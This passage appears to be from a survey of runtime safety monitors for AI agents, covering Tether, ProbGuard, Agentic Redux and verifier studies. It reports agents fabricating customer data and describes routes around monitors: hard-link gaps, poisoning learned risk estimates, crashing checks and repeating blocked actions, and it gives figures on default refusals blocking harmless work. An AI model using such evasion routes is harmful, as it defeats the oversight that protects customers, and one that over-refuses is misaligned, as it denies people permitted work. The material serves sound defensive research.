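Unlike the refund cap, which depends on a few numbers, the rule about customer records depends on where data has been. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, handles such rules for agents that write their plans as code. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the plans use a restricted form of Python, and CaMeL checks each tool call against the origin of its data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticizes the choice of Python, because its dynamic types, exceptions and ability to inspect itself make it hard to guarantee where information flows.

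CaMeL also needs to know in advance what each tool does. For an agent that types shell commands, nobody does. A command such as `python report.py` may read any file and contact any server, and its text reveals neither. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, deal with this by running each command before deciding whether to allow it:

1. Tether runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system, and a proxy holds its network requests.
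2. It records the program's system calls, the requests by which a program asks the operating system to open a file or connect to a server.
3. It translates these into a sequence of 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "copy" or "upload".
4. A monitor written in Lean checks each action against the policy and updates the labels on files.
5. If the policy permits the actions, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards them.

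In the paper's example, `servers.csv` is sensitive, `report.txt` is public, and the policy allows uploads of public files only.

| Command | Label of `report.txt` afterward | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| upload `report.txt` | Public | allow |
| copy `servers.csv` to `report.txt` | Sensitive | allow |
| upload `report.txt` | Sensitive | block |

The first and last commands are identical, so a checker that looks at one command at a time can't tell them apart. Dogwood can, because it also checks past events, but it needs a separate pattern for each number of copies between the original file and the upload. In Tether, the label moves with each copy, so one rule covers any number of copies.

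Let σ(*f*) be the label of file *f*, and let *T* be the label of everything the agent has seen so far. The sign ⊔ combines two labels into the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Leaving aside the labels on folders, the main updates are:

- copy *f* to *g*: σ′(*g*) = σ(*f*)
- read *f*: *T*′ = *T* ⊔ σ(*f*)
- write to *g*: σ′(*g*) = σ(*g*) ⊔ *T*

Under the stricter labeling rule described earlier, anything an agent writes after reading a sensitive file is labeled at least sensitive, so the rule also blocks harmless messages. But copying a file does not change *T*, so an agent can back up a sensitive file without reading it and still send ordinary messages afterward.

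### What Tether's developers proved and measured

The test policy has 24 rules. A language model wrote proofs that the policy preserves seven invariants, and Lean checked the proofs. They cover every finite sequence of permitted abstract actions. One invariant keeps secret data on local machines, and another prevents the agent from gaining administrator rights after it has seen sensitive or untrusted data.

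Confidentiality labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. The core of the invariant "no secret data enters the agent's context" is that *T* never rises above Sensitive. *T* starts at or below Sensitive, and only reading a file or receiving data from the network can raise it. The policy blocks both actions when the data is labeled Secret. Combining two labels that are each at most Sensitive gives a label that is at most Sensitive, so *T* stays within that limit after every step. Lean also checked the harder part, that data which began as Secret can't lose its label on the way to the agent.

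Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two sets of programming and system-administration tasks. They compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command. They ran Auto Mode with Claude Sonnet 5, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy in its instructions.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
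| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The 344 attacks include only those in which Tether can observe and represent every action. The researchers left out runs with background processes or database queries, though a stricter policy can block both entirely. They also left out attacks that break no data-flow rule, such as planting malicious code in a file the agent may edit. They judge that 28.2% of the runs in one set of tasks and 22.1% in the other need a language model to inspect the content, which a formal monitor cannot do.

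The false-alarm rate may also be higher on new tasks, because the researchers refined the policy on traces from the same benchmarks. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task had not requested, and a company might want to block some of those edits anyway. Another 17 came from commands such as `grep -r`, which searches every file in a folder. When such a command opens a secret file, Tether must treat the file's contents as known to the agent.

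### Checking the resulting state

The guard on refunds inspects the request. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design called Agentic Redux that instead inspects the state the request would produce. A human expert writes an ontology, a structured description of a field's entities, processes and roles, and a language model derives the agents' jobs and the invariants from it.

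Each agent sees only its own part of the state and can only propose changes. A central component called the meta-agent takes one proposal at a time, computes the new state, and tests every invariant on it. If all of them hold, the new state takes effect. If any fails, the old state remains, and the meta-agent either rejects the proposal or refers it to a person. Either way, it adds one entry to a permanent log.

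Sterling's example is a shared budget of $100,000. One agent wants to spend $45,000 and another $60,000. Each amount fits the budget, but together they come to $105,000. The meta-agent approves whichever proposal arrives first and rejects the other. By the theorem, if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every state the system can reach, whatever the agents answer and in whatever order their proposals arrive. The proof works by induction because only an approval changes the state, and every approval follows a successful test.

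Testing the result can catch errors that testing the request would miss. A refund of −$400 would produce a state with *reserved* = 50 and *paid* = 450, which violates *paid* ≤ *reserved*, so the meta-agent would reject it even if nobody had thought of negative refunds. The same test catches faults in the code that computes the new state.

One of Sterling's two applications is billing for drug tests under an Arizona health program. The program covers three detailed tests in 90 days for a patient who has gone more than 90 days without a positive result, and one every seven days for a patient who tested positive within the last 30 days. Suppose a patient in the first group has a detailed test on March 23, and a quick test detects opioids on March 26. A second detailed test that day is not covered, because the quick test has moved the patient to the stricter limit. A billing agent with the previous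 day's information would wrongly treat the second test as covered, but the meta-agent has the new result.

The evidence for this guarantee is weaker than for Tether's. Sterling wrote the proof in the typed lambda calculus, a mathematical model of programs, and not in a proof checker. A language model generated about 90% of the appendix that contains the proof, and Sterling found and corrected errors in earlier versions. Both applications have working code, but the proof does not cover it, and Sterling recommends adding a separate layer that watches for the failures the theorem excludes. When a proposal is referred to a person, the theorem holds only if that person does not approve a state that breaks an invariant.

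### What still has to be trusted

All these guarantees depend on a trusted base, the parts that nobody has proved correct. The language model is no longer one of those parts, but several others remain, and testing has found faults in some of them.

In Moon and Varshney's document-retrieval workflow, the template for the safety rule had a list of tool calls but no list of documents read. In the comparison run where the language model could see the code, it wrote a specification that always left the list of tool calls empty. Dafny proved that every tool call on the list was approved, which is true of an empty list no matter which documents the agent reads. The specification passed all three automatic checks. When the model couldn't see the code, it recorded document reads as tool calls, and the rule had some effect.

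*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a checkpoint with a core proved in Lean and gives an example of rules that are too loose. The agent's task is to send Alice the public part of a report, once. A policy that requires only public text and Alice's address also lets the agent send her unrelated public text. Requiring the text to come from the tool that removes confidential fields is still not enough, because the agent can run an attacker's document through the same tool. The policy also has to specify which document the tool is given.

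Revising a rule can introduce new faults. Suppose an agent may delete *A* once and *B* once, and the checkpoint uses the first permission that fits. The list has a permission for *B*, then one for *A*. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting *A* uses it up, so the agent can no longer delete *B* but can delete *A* again. Shivakumar and colleagues built a check for whether a revision preserves existing workflows. Of the 51 revisions they wrote to test it, the check approved all 21 that preserved workflows and none of the other 30.

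The translation from real events to formal ones is another weak point. Tether's proofs begin with abstract actions, so if Tether misses a copy, a sensitive file keeps a public label even though the proofs remain valid. Sistla and colleagues looked for such gaps by generating chains of file operations with known correct labels, carrying them out by randomly chosen methods, and comparing the results. They also had an AI agent try to get past the monitor, and 40% of its attacks on the first version succeeded. One gap involved hard links, which give a single file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, no attack succeeded. This is strong evidence about the methods the agent tried, but it does not prove that the translation is correct.

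A similar gap can exist between a theorem and the system it describes. Lean checks the theorems in *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' long-term memory, but only a written argument connects the Lean model to the paper's definitions. Users also have to trust the proof checker and the compiler that turns verified code into a running program.

The checkpoint runs on top of the operating system, which can have flaws of its own. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let ordinary users gain administrator rights and went unnoticed for nearly a decade before researchers disclosed it in April 2026. An agent that exploited such a flaw could alter the checkpoint or go around it. Linux also has legitimate ways to move data without the usual read and write calls, and Tether has to block them because it can't follow the data.

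The tools must also work as described. In the report example, the checkpoint takes Alice's address from a company directory. If an attacker has changed the directory, the report goes to the attacker even though the checkpoint enforces its rule correctly. Likewise, marking a tool's output as public does not remove a secret that the tool failed to delete.

Finally, the proofs make assumptions about timing. Shivakumar and colleagues assume that calls arrive one at a time, and Moon and Varshney's formal model leaves out concurrency. Their theorems would rule out the two simultaneous $150 refunds described earlier only if the running checkpoint handles requests in sequence.

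## Estimating whether a violation is likely

The verdict "inconclusive" covers very different situations. One agent may have only read a customer's record, while another has read it and then called a tool run by another company. Neither has leaked the record, but the second is closer to doing so. A monitor that estimates probabilities can show this difference and raise an alarm while the agent can still change course. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) calls this predictive runtime verification. The monitor estimates the chance that a likely continuation of the observed trace will break a rule.

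Such estimates are most useful where blocking a single call doesn't help. For example, a checkpoint can't stop a five-day deadline from passing or detect whether a paraphrase reveals a record.

### A Markov model of the customer-service agent

A Markov chain is a set of states and the probabilities of moving from each state to the next, which are assumed to depend only on the current state. To build one from recorded runs, an expert chooses which facts matter, and a program uses them to assign each moment of each run to a state. The program then estimates each probability by counting how often each step followed a given state. If the agent was in the state "record read" 1,000 times and called an outside tool next on 100 of those occasions, the estimated probability of that step is 0.1.

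Suppose the counts for the customer-service agent give these probabilities:

| Current state | Returns to "record read" | Calls the outside tool | Leaks the record | Finishes safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record read | – | 0.1 | – | 0.9 |
| Outside tool called | 0.7 | – | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Let *r* be the chance of an eventual leak after reading the record, and *t* the chance after calling the tool. Then

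*r* = 0.1*t*
*t* = 0.2 + 0.7*r*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *t* = 0.2 + 0.07*t*, so *t* = 0.2 / 0.93 = 21.5% and *r* = 2.2%. Most of the 2.2% comes from runs that leak on the first tool call, which have probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. The rest comes from runs that return to the record and call the tool again.

The tool call raised the risk tenfold without breaking any rule. An alarm set at 10% would sound after the tool call but not after the read. Real models have more states, and a program called a probabilistic model checker solves the larger set of equations. For a rule with a deadline, the state must also include the time left.

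### ProbGuard

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, apply this method to a household robot and a driving system. They first posted the work under the name Pro2Guard. Their example for the robot is a rule that it must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The system works in four steps:

1. An expert defines the unsafe state using facts that are either true or false, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen".
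2. ProbGuard turns recorded runs into sequences of these facts and counts the transitions. In one model, the agent turned the stove on after 31 of 184 visits to a state, which gives 16.8%.
3. It adds one to the count of every transition that is possible in principle, so that a transition missing from the data doesn't get a probability of zero.
4. During a run, it looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state and intervenes if this falls below a threshold θ.

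A higher θ makes the monitor stricter. In the customer-service example, the chance of staying safe is 97.8% after the read and 78.5% after the tool call, so θ = 0.9 would trigger an intervention at the tool call and θ = 0.7 would not.

ProbGuard can intervene by stopping the agent, or by adding a warning to the prompt and letting the agent plan again. The warning names the rule, the current state and the dangerous transition. ProbGuard's developers tested both options on a household agent that used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

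| Intervention | Unsafe behavior | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn and replan, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting cut unsafe behavior by 93.6%, but at least 87% of its runs ended with neither a violation nor a completed task. Warning the agent cut unsafe behavior by 65.4% and kept about four-fifths of the completed tasks. Warning did better on both measures than stopping at θ = 0.5, which suggests that an early warning is more useful when the agent can act on it. However, the warning is only text in a prompt, so the model can ignore it.

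Dantas and colleagues treat the 65.4% as the result of one household-agent study and note that runtime monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. They give their lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

### Warning times and false alarms

The driving tests used Apollo, an autonomous driving platform whose decisions come from neural networks and hand-written logic, not from a language model. ProbGuard warned of the violation in all seven scenarios. Its earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but that was with θ set to 0.7, where it also raised an alarm on every safe run. The early warning therefore doesn't show that ProbGuard can tell unsafe runs from safe ones, since a monitor that always raises an alarm would also warn early.

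At θ = 0.5 the false-alarm rate was 75%, and only θ = 0.3 produced no false alarms. At that setting, four scenarios had 6 to 16 seconds of warning, and the other three had 0.77, 0.34 and 0.01 seconds. Since each check took about 0.1 seconds, the 0.01-second warning would have arrived too late to use.

### Margins and calibrated thresholds

A monitor can also measure how far the current state is from a violation, without estimating any probabilities. Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for quantities that change over time, gives each formula a margin, called its robustness, that measures this distance. *Confidence over Time* (2026), which applies the logic to a language model's confidence at each step of its reasoning, defines the margin of a condition *s* ≥ *c* as *s* − *c*. The condition holds if the margin is positive and fails if it is negative. For the refund cap, the margin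 is 500 − *total*, so it is $50 when a customer has received $450. If a condition must always hold, the margin for the whole run is the smallest margin at any step.

A margin can be computed without training data, but it doesn't show how likely the agent is to violate the invariant. Its meaning also depends on its units, since a margin of 0.4 could refer to speed or to distance. A requirement such as "verified before reading" has no natural scale for measuring a margin.

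The ProbGuard paper compares ProbGuard with REDriver, a driving monitor that uses these margins, and concludes that ProbGuard predicts violations earlier. That is true at ProbGuard's strict settings. But with ProbGuard at θ = 0.3 and REDriver at its most cautious setting, ProbGuard gave more warning in two scenarios, the same in two and less in three. The false-alarm test covered only ProbGuard, so the comparison doesn't show which monitor is better for the same number of false alarms.

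Both kinds of monitor need a threshold, and conformal prediction can set one from past cases. Suppose a company has 99 recorded runs that ended in a leak, and notes the highest risk score each run reached before the leak. If it sets the alarm threshold at the tenth-lowest of these scores, a new leaking run has at most a 10% chance of staying below it. This holds even if the scores are poor estimates of probability, as long as the new run comes from the same mix as the old ones. Poor scores cause more false alarms. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested conformal calibration on agents that edit code and play games, and the violation rates came close to the chosen targets.

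### AgentGuard, and predictions made by a language model

ProbGuard learns its model before deployment and then keeps it fixed. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning the model while the agent works. One component turns the agent's inputs and outputs into events, a second updates the transition probabilities, and a third recalculates the risks with the model checker Storm. A dashboard shows the results and can send an alert or start an automatic response when a figure crosses a threshold.

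AgentGuard uses a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choices from the uncertain results of those choices and so can be used to find the worst-case risk. In the customer-service example, suppose the agent chooses whether to call the outside tool, and only the tool's results are random. If the agent calls the tool every time, then *r* = *t* and *t* = 0.2 + 0.7*t*, so the risk of a leak is 66.7%. The earlier figure of 2.2% applies only to an agent that calls the tool one time in ten.

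Koohestani illustrates the design with RepairAgent, a program that fixes software bugs. A learned model could show, for instance, that the agent searches the code 75% of the time after forming a hypothesis, or that it is likely to exceed its budget. But AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani reports no safety measurements. Developers also have to define the states by hand, and rechecking the whole model after each update may be slow for complex agents.

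Another option is to have a language model predict an action's consequences. *Watchdogs and Oracles* suggests this, while keeping the monitor and its enforcement formal. The newer *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving such predictions more influence over the agent did not steadily improve safety. Using them as constraints could help, but the benefit varied with the model and the environment, some agents completed fewer tasks, and compute use rose substantially.

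### Contracts that include a probability

A system with several parts needs a way to combine their risks. A probabilistic assume-guarantee contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee, as ContrAgent's contracts do, but the guarantee only has to hold with probability at least *p*. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose chaining these contracts so that each guarantee supplies the next contract's assumption.

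Their example is a robot in a care home. The first layer checks the plan against the caregiver's request and the home's policies. The second checks that the robot is certified to act in its surroundings, and the third controls its movements. They argue that no single check can replace all three, because the necessary information arrives at different times.

Suppose the layers work with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%. The chance that all three work depends on how their failures are related:

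| What the company knows | Calculation | Chance that all three work |
|---|---|---|
| Only the three rates | 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 | at least 77.0% |
| The failures are independent | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 | 78.7% |
| Each layer's rate on cases that passed the earlier layers | 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 | 85.7% |

The first line holds in every case, because the overall failure rate can't exceed 23%, the sum of 5%, 10% and 8%. The last line is higher because it assumes that the first layer removes some plans that would have caused trouble later. All of these rates are illustrative. The paper argues a position and reports no experiments, and Bensalem and colleagues say that nobody yet has a full method for estimating the conditional rates from agents' traces.

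Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested the assumption of independence directly. Their contracts have three parameters, *p*, δ and *k*. With probability at least *p*, the agent must obey every hard rule at every step. With probability at least *p*, it must also recover within *k* steps whenever its score on the soft rules falls more than δ below perfect. (Other papers define δ and *k* differently, so a company should check the definitions before comparing figures.)

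In 18,000 tasks where one agent handed its work to another, agents using the same model both failed on 90.0% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between their failures, but choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

This matters most when the second agent's job is to catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose a writer and a reviewer each fail on 10% of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of tasks. If they fail together on 90% of the tasks where either fails, both fail on about 9.5% of tasks, and the reviewer catches almost none of the writer's mistakes. When every part has to succeed, as in the care-home example, shared failures make the system more reliable than multiplying their success rates would suggest.

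A reliability bound that assumes nothing about how failures are related is safe but often useless. Four components that each work 75% of the time have a guaranteed joint reliability of zero, since their failure rates add up to 100%. Bhardwaj and colleagues improve on this by measuring how often components succeed together and calculating the worst case consistent with those measurements. For one system with four stages, measuring fourteen quantities instead of ten raised the guaranteed reliability from 24.6% to 41.2%. They also prove that fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence can be worse than having no model, because if the model is wrong, more data narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

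### How much data an estimate needs

ProbGuard built each of its models from 30 runs. In the customer-service example, there is a 52% chance that 30 runs would contain no leak, in which case simple counting would estimate the risk as zero.

Adding one to each count avoids the zero but introduces a guess. If the 30 runs include three tool calls, and two returned to the record while one finished safely, the adjusted probability of a leak after a tool call is 1 in 6. This gives an overall risk of 17.7% after the tool call and 2.1% after the read. Both figures are close to the true ones only by luck, because an agent that never leaked could have produced the same counts and would have received the same estimate.

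A formal guarantee would have required between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household models. For the driving models, it would have required between 185 and 1,016, using a weaker method that treats transitions missing from the data as impossible. The developers acknowledge that their 30 runs fall below these numbers and present the results as evidence of practical usefulness, not as certification. Even the larger samples would guarantee the estimated probability only to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. That may be enough to distinguish a 50% risk from a 5% risk, but not to establish a risk of 2%.

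Small errors in the transition probabilities can also cause large errors in the estimated risk. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 99.9% chance of staying in the same state, a 0.05% chance of leaking, and a 0.05% chance of finishing safely. Its eventual risk of leaking is 50%. If the chance of leaking at each step is 0.1% instead, and the chance of finishing safely is unchanged, the risk is 67%. The driving models had this problem because the car remained in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time.

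A company can avoid the Markov model by testing whole runs. If the true risk per run is *p*, the chance that *N* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest risk that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*)

*CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same formula to certify policies trained by reinforcement learning.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the risk |
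|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 1,600 | 0.19% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A company needs about 1,600 test runs without a leak to show that the risk of a leak is below 0.19% per run. At that limit, an agent handling 10,000 cases a day could still leak 19 records a day. If one leak occurs during testing, the company needs about 2,500 runs instead.

The runs also have to be independent. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that test cases often come from a few templates, and similar cases tend to pass or fail together. If cases come in groups of *m* with a correlation of ρ within each group, a common correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 1,600 runs count as about 840 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 0.36%. Counting every tool call as a separate test would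 be a worse mistake, because each call depends on the ones before it.

Kaur argues that clean test results are strong evidence against common failures. At a failure rate of 1%, 520 independent tests would all come out clean only 0.5% of the time. At a rate of 0.01%, they would all come out clean 95% of the time, so clean results are almost no evidence against failures that rare.

### When the estimate no longer applies

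A risk estimate describes the agent's habits and can become wrong when they change, whereas the proof of the refund cap covers every request and stays valid. ProbGuard names the Markov assumption, that the next state depends only on the current one, as a primary threat to its results. If the facts chosen to describe the state leave out something that affects what happens next, the probabilities will be wrong, and the formal guarantee does not cover this error.

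**A new model version.** Suppose an update makes the agent call the outside tool after 30% of reads instead of 10%. The risk after reading a record rises from 2.2% to 7.6%, but the monitor still reports 2.2%. Bensalem and colleagues say the contracts can stay the same after such a change, but the probabilities must be re-estimated from new traces. The 1,600 clean runs therefore count only for the version that produced them. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a regression test for new versions that runs an agent's tests repeatedly and passes the agent only if the lower confidence limit on its success rate is above the required level.

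The transitions can reveal a change before many leaks occur. In 100 runs, the update would raise expected tool calls from 11 to 38, but expected leaks only from about 2 to 8. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a drift score that combines rule violations with a comparison between the agent's recent actions and those in a reference period.

Kaur shows that a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless something connects the test cases to the real ones. Suppose all 1,600 test runs concern refunds, but 5% of real requests come from relatives closing a dead customer's account. If the agent leaks the customer's record in half of those cases, the overall risk is at least 2.5%, about 13 times the certified limit. Unfamiliar requests are also hard to recognize. Bensalem and colleagues cite tests in which leading language models missed 12.24% of requests outside their assigned field,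 and 70.72% when those requests were disguised.

An attacker looks for the rare case that causes a violation and then repeats it. If a hidden instruction in a tool's reply makes the agent leak the record nine times in ten, a monitor trained on ordinary runs still reports a risk of 21.5%. If the monitor learns during operation, an attacker may also be able to change its estimate. For example, if 20 of 100 tool calls led to a leak, 900 additional harmless calls would reduce the estimated leak rate from 20% to 2%.

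Attackers can also target the threshold. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) warns against systems that automatically relax their threshold while recovering from a violation. An attacker who can trigger this recovery might raise the tolerated risk from 10% to 25%, and the tool call at 21.5% would then no longer cause an alarm. The paper's design therefore never lets the system relax its own threshold and notifies a person instead.

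## Choosing between allowing, blocking, repairing and asking a person

A checkpoint can do more with a tool call than allow or refuse it. It can replace the call with one that obeys the rules, undo some effects of earlier calls, or hold the call until a person decides. A company can choose the response to each kind of result in advance:

| Result of the check | Response |
|---|---|
| The action obeys every rule | Allow it |
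| The action breaks a rule, but a small change would fix it | Substitute the compliant action, or give the agent the reason so that it can try again |
| The action breaks a rule that nobody may waive | Refuse it |
| The action breaks a rule that a named person may waive | Ask that person |
| The checker reaches no answer | Hold the action, then ask or refuse |
| The action breaks no rule but makes a later violation more likely | Compare the costs of allowing, refusing and asking |
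| No rule covers the action | Refuse it and report the gap to the owner of the rules |
| A tool's result contradicts the tool's description | Stop the run and roll back what the company can still undo |

A substitute call has to serve the purpose of the original call as well as obey the rules. Suppose a customer has already received $450 in refunds under the $500 cap, and the agent requests another $100. The checkpoint could issue $50 instead, but that would leave the customer short if the company owes them $100. The checkpoint also has to report the change to the agent, which would otherwise tell the customer to expect $100.

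Rolling back works only for effects that the company controls. Tether can discard file changes, but nobody can recall a sent email. After a mistaken refund, the company can only ask for the money back, and the customer may refuse.

In the case in the table's last row, the run has to stop because the earlier proofs relied on the tool behaving as described. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that aborts the run in this case. For example, if a payment tool is supposed to return a confirmation number and returns none, any conclusion that depends on the payment having gone through is no longer reliable.

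### Rules that nobody may waive

The company has to decide which rules allow exceptions before a violation occurs. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) writes this distinction into its rules. The system always blocks `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on a computer. It allows other uses of `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and its contents, if the user consents.

In the customer-service example, suppose nobody may waive the identity check, but the finance manager may raise one customer's refund cap by up to $1,500. The exception can be part of the invariant:

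□ ∀*c*: (refunded(*c*) ≤ 500 + extra(*c*) ∧ extra(*c*) ≤ 1,500)

Here extra(*c*) is the extra amount that the manager has approved for customer *c*. The inductive proof still works, and it now shows that no customer ever receives more than $2,000. It also shows that the manager may cancel only the part of the extra amount that the agent hasn't used, a condition the company might have missed. If a customer has received $900, for example, canceling the whole extra amount would make the formula false.

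An exception someone grants outside the formula has no such protection. The checkpoint should therefore block violations of the identity rule without asking anyone, since a reviewer could only confirm the block or wrongly overturn it.

### Timeouts, errors and actions that no rule covers

When a checker returns "undecided", asking a person helps only if the person can judge something that the checker can't. A reviewer can read an email and see whether it gives away a customer's record. But if a solver runs out of time on a long list of network permissions, a reviewer is unlikely to find a dangerous combination by reading the same list. Having the agent request less access may work better. A solver that can't settle a request for access to a whole server may quickly settle one for a single folder.

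In Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, a language model writes a plan and a program tries to prove that every path through it obeys the rules. If the proof still fails after eight retries, Soteria uses the plan with the most successful partial verification and warns the agent about the rules it could not prove the plan obeys. A monitor then checks each call with its actual values, which is much easier than checking every possible path.

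The checking code can also crash. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) lets the call through when this happens, to avoid blocking legitimate work. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) instead blocks a call if any value the rules need is missing or malformed. This prevents mistakes with negative conditions. For example, if a rule allows refunds when the account is *not* frozen and the account's status is missing, a carelessly written check may find that the status doesn't equal "frozen" and allow the refund. For irreversible actions, blocking on errors is the only choice that preserves the guarantee, because otherwise an attacker who can crash the check could bypass it.

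A similar choice arises when an agent keeps proposing forbidden calls. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) permanently block the call once the agent has used up its retries, and send a person the full history. RefineAct instead lets the agent's last proposed action proceed after three failed attempts, unless the agent is trying to declare the task finished. An agent could get a forbidden action through such a system by repeating it.

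LeanGuard refuses actions that no rule covers by default. Sankar and colleagues tested this policy on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, with permissions that let the agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of harmless tasks that the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely require changes, completion stayed at about 75%. Refusing by default therefore blocks a lot of harmless work unless the permissions cover it.

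After a refusal of this kind, a reviewer can decide whether this one call should go ahead. The same gap in the rules will stop the next agent too, so the owner of the rules has to decide whether to permit such calls in general.

### The verifier tax

A refusal prevents one violation but leaves the task unfinished. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens next in 2,970 simulated customer-service runs on τ-bench, the benchmark that Kamath and colleagues used for Agent-C. The runs used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B.

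In the strictest setup, the same language model planned each step, proposed an action and then checked the proposal against the company's policy, without a formal monitor. The agent could revise a rejected proposal, but after three rejections in one turn the system accepted the last proposal anyway. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings.

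| Model and tasks | All successes, without → with policy verifier | Safe successes, without → with policy verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

The gap between 94% and 5% exists partly because a single violation makes the whole run unsafe. If an agent proposes ten forbidden calls and the verifier has an independent 94% chance of stopping each one, at least one gets through in 46% of runs.

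Sah and colleagues attribute most of the violations to "integrity leaks", in which the model invents data it should have obtained. With GPT-OSS-20B, this happened in 93.7% of retail runs. In one run, a user was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The simulated store accepted the search, and the agent completed the task without identifying the real customer. This was hard to stop because the verifier's instructions required it to approve every search for a customer's identity.

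Dantas and colleagues take the result as a sign that blocked agents look for other unsafe routes. The figures support this only weakly, because agents almost never succeeded safely even without a verifier, and the "John Doe" run had no verifier to evade. The study shows that this verifier did not turn unsafe successes into safe ones, but not that blocking caused the unsafe behavior.

These models recovered poorly after being blocked. At best, GPT-OSS-20B completed about a fifth of the tasks in which it had been blocked, and some of those successes were unsafe. More attempts would probably not have helped, because in the 28 runs where the agent reached the limit of three rejections, the verifier gave the same reason each time and the agent didn't act on it. With checking, the agent also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Sah and colleagues call this increase the "verifier tax", while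 Dantas and colleagues use the term for the gap between blocked actions and safe completions.

Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of this result and gave it their lowest certainty rating. Larger models may recover better. Agent-C, which has the model rewrite forbidden calls, raised safe success on the same benchmark. The result is best read as a warning about one design, in which a small model checks itself and offers little help after a refusal.

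Sah and colleagues propose a rule that would address the invented data directly. The checkpoint would reject any identifier that has not already appeared in the session:

□ ∀*x*: (uses_id(*x*) → ◆supplied(*x*))

This has the same form as the identity rule, so an ordinary monitor can enforce it without judging whether "John Doe" sounds plausible.

### Giving the agent a way forward

Blocking can complete a task by itself when the correct outcome is to change nothing. In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the tools carry out any well-formed request, even a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues added four simple checks to these tasks. With GPT-4o mini, the checks raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repetition gave almost the same gain. With the newer GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though in a single experiment.

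The benefit depended on the tools and on the quality of each check. In retail, where the tools already refuse most forbidden requests, similar checks brought no improvement. One airline check blocked 161 cancellations, all correctly, but another blocked 42 baggage changes, only two of them correctly. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from its own checks on τ²-bench.

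If a task still needs another action after a block, the agent has to find it. Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, to compare bare refusals with refusals that name the broken rule and give a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". Average success on τ²-bench was 72.7% without a checkpoint, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with reasons. Giving reasons also cut blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the share of blocked actions that the agent later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. That share is low partly because many blocked actions should never have gone ahead.

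*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) also has the agent choose whether to revise or abandon a flagged call. It then checks any revised call again, which matters because a repair can break a different rule.

A program can sometimes find the repair without the model. For a refused call with arguments *x*, LeanGuard's repair tool searches a limited set of alternatives for an *x*′ such that

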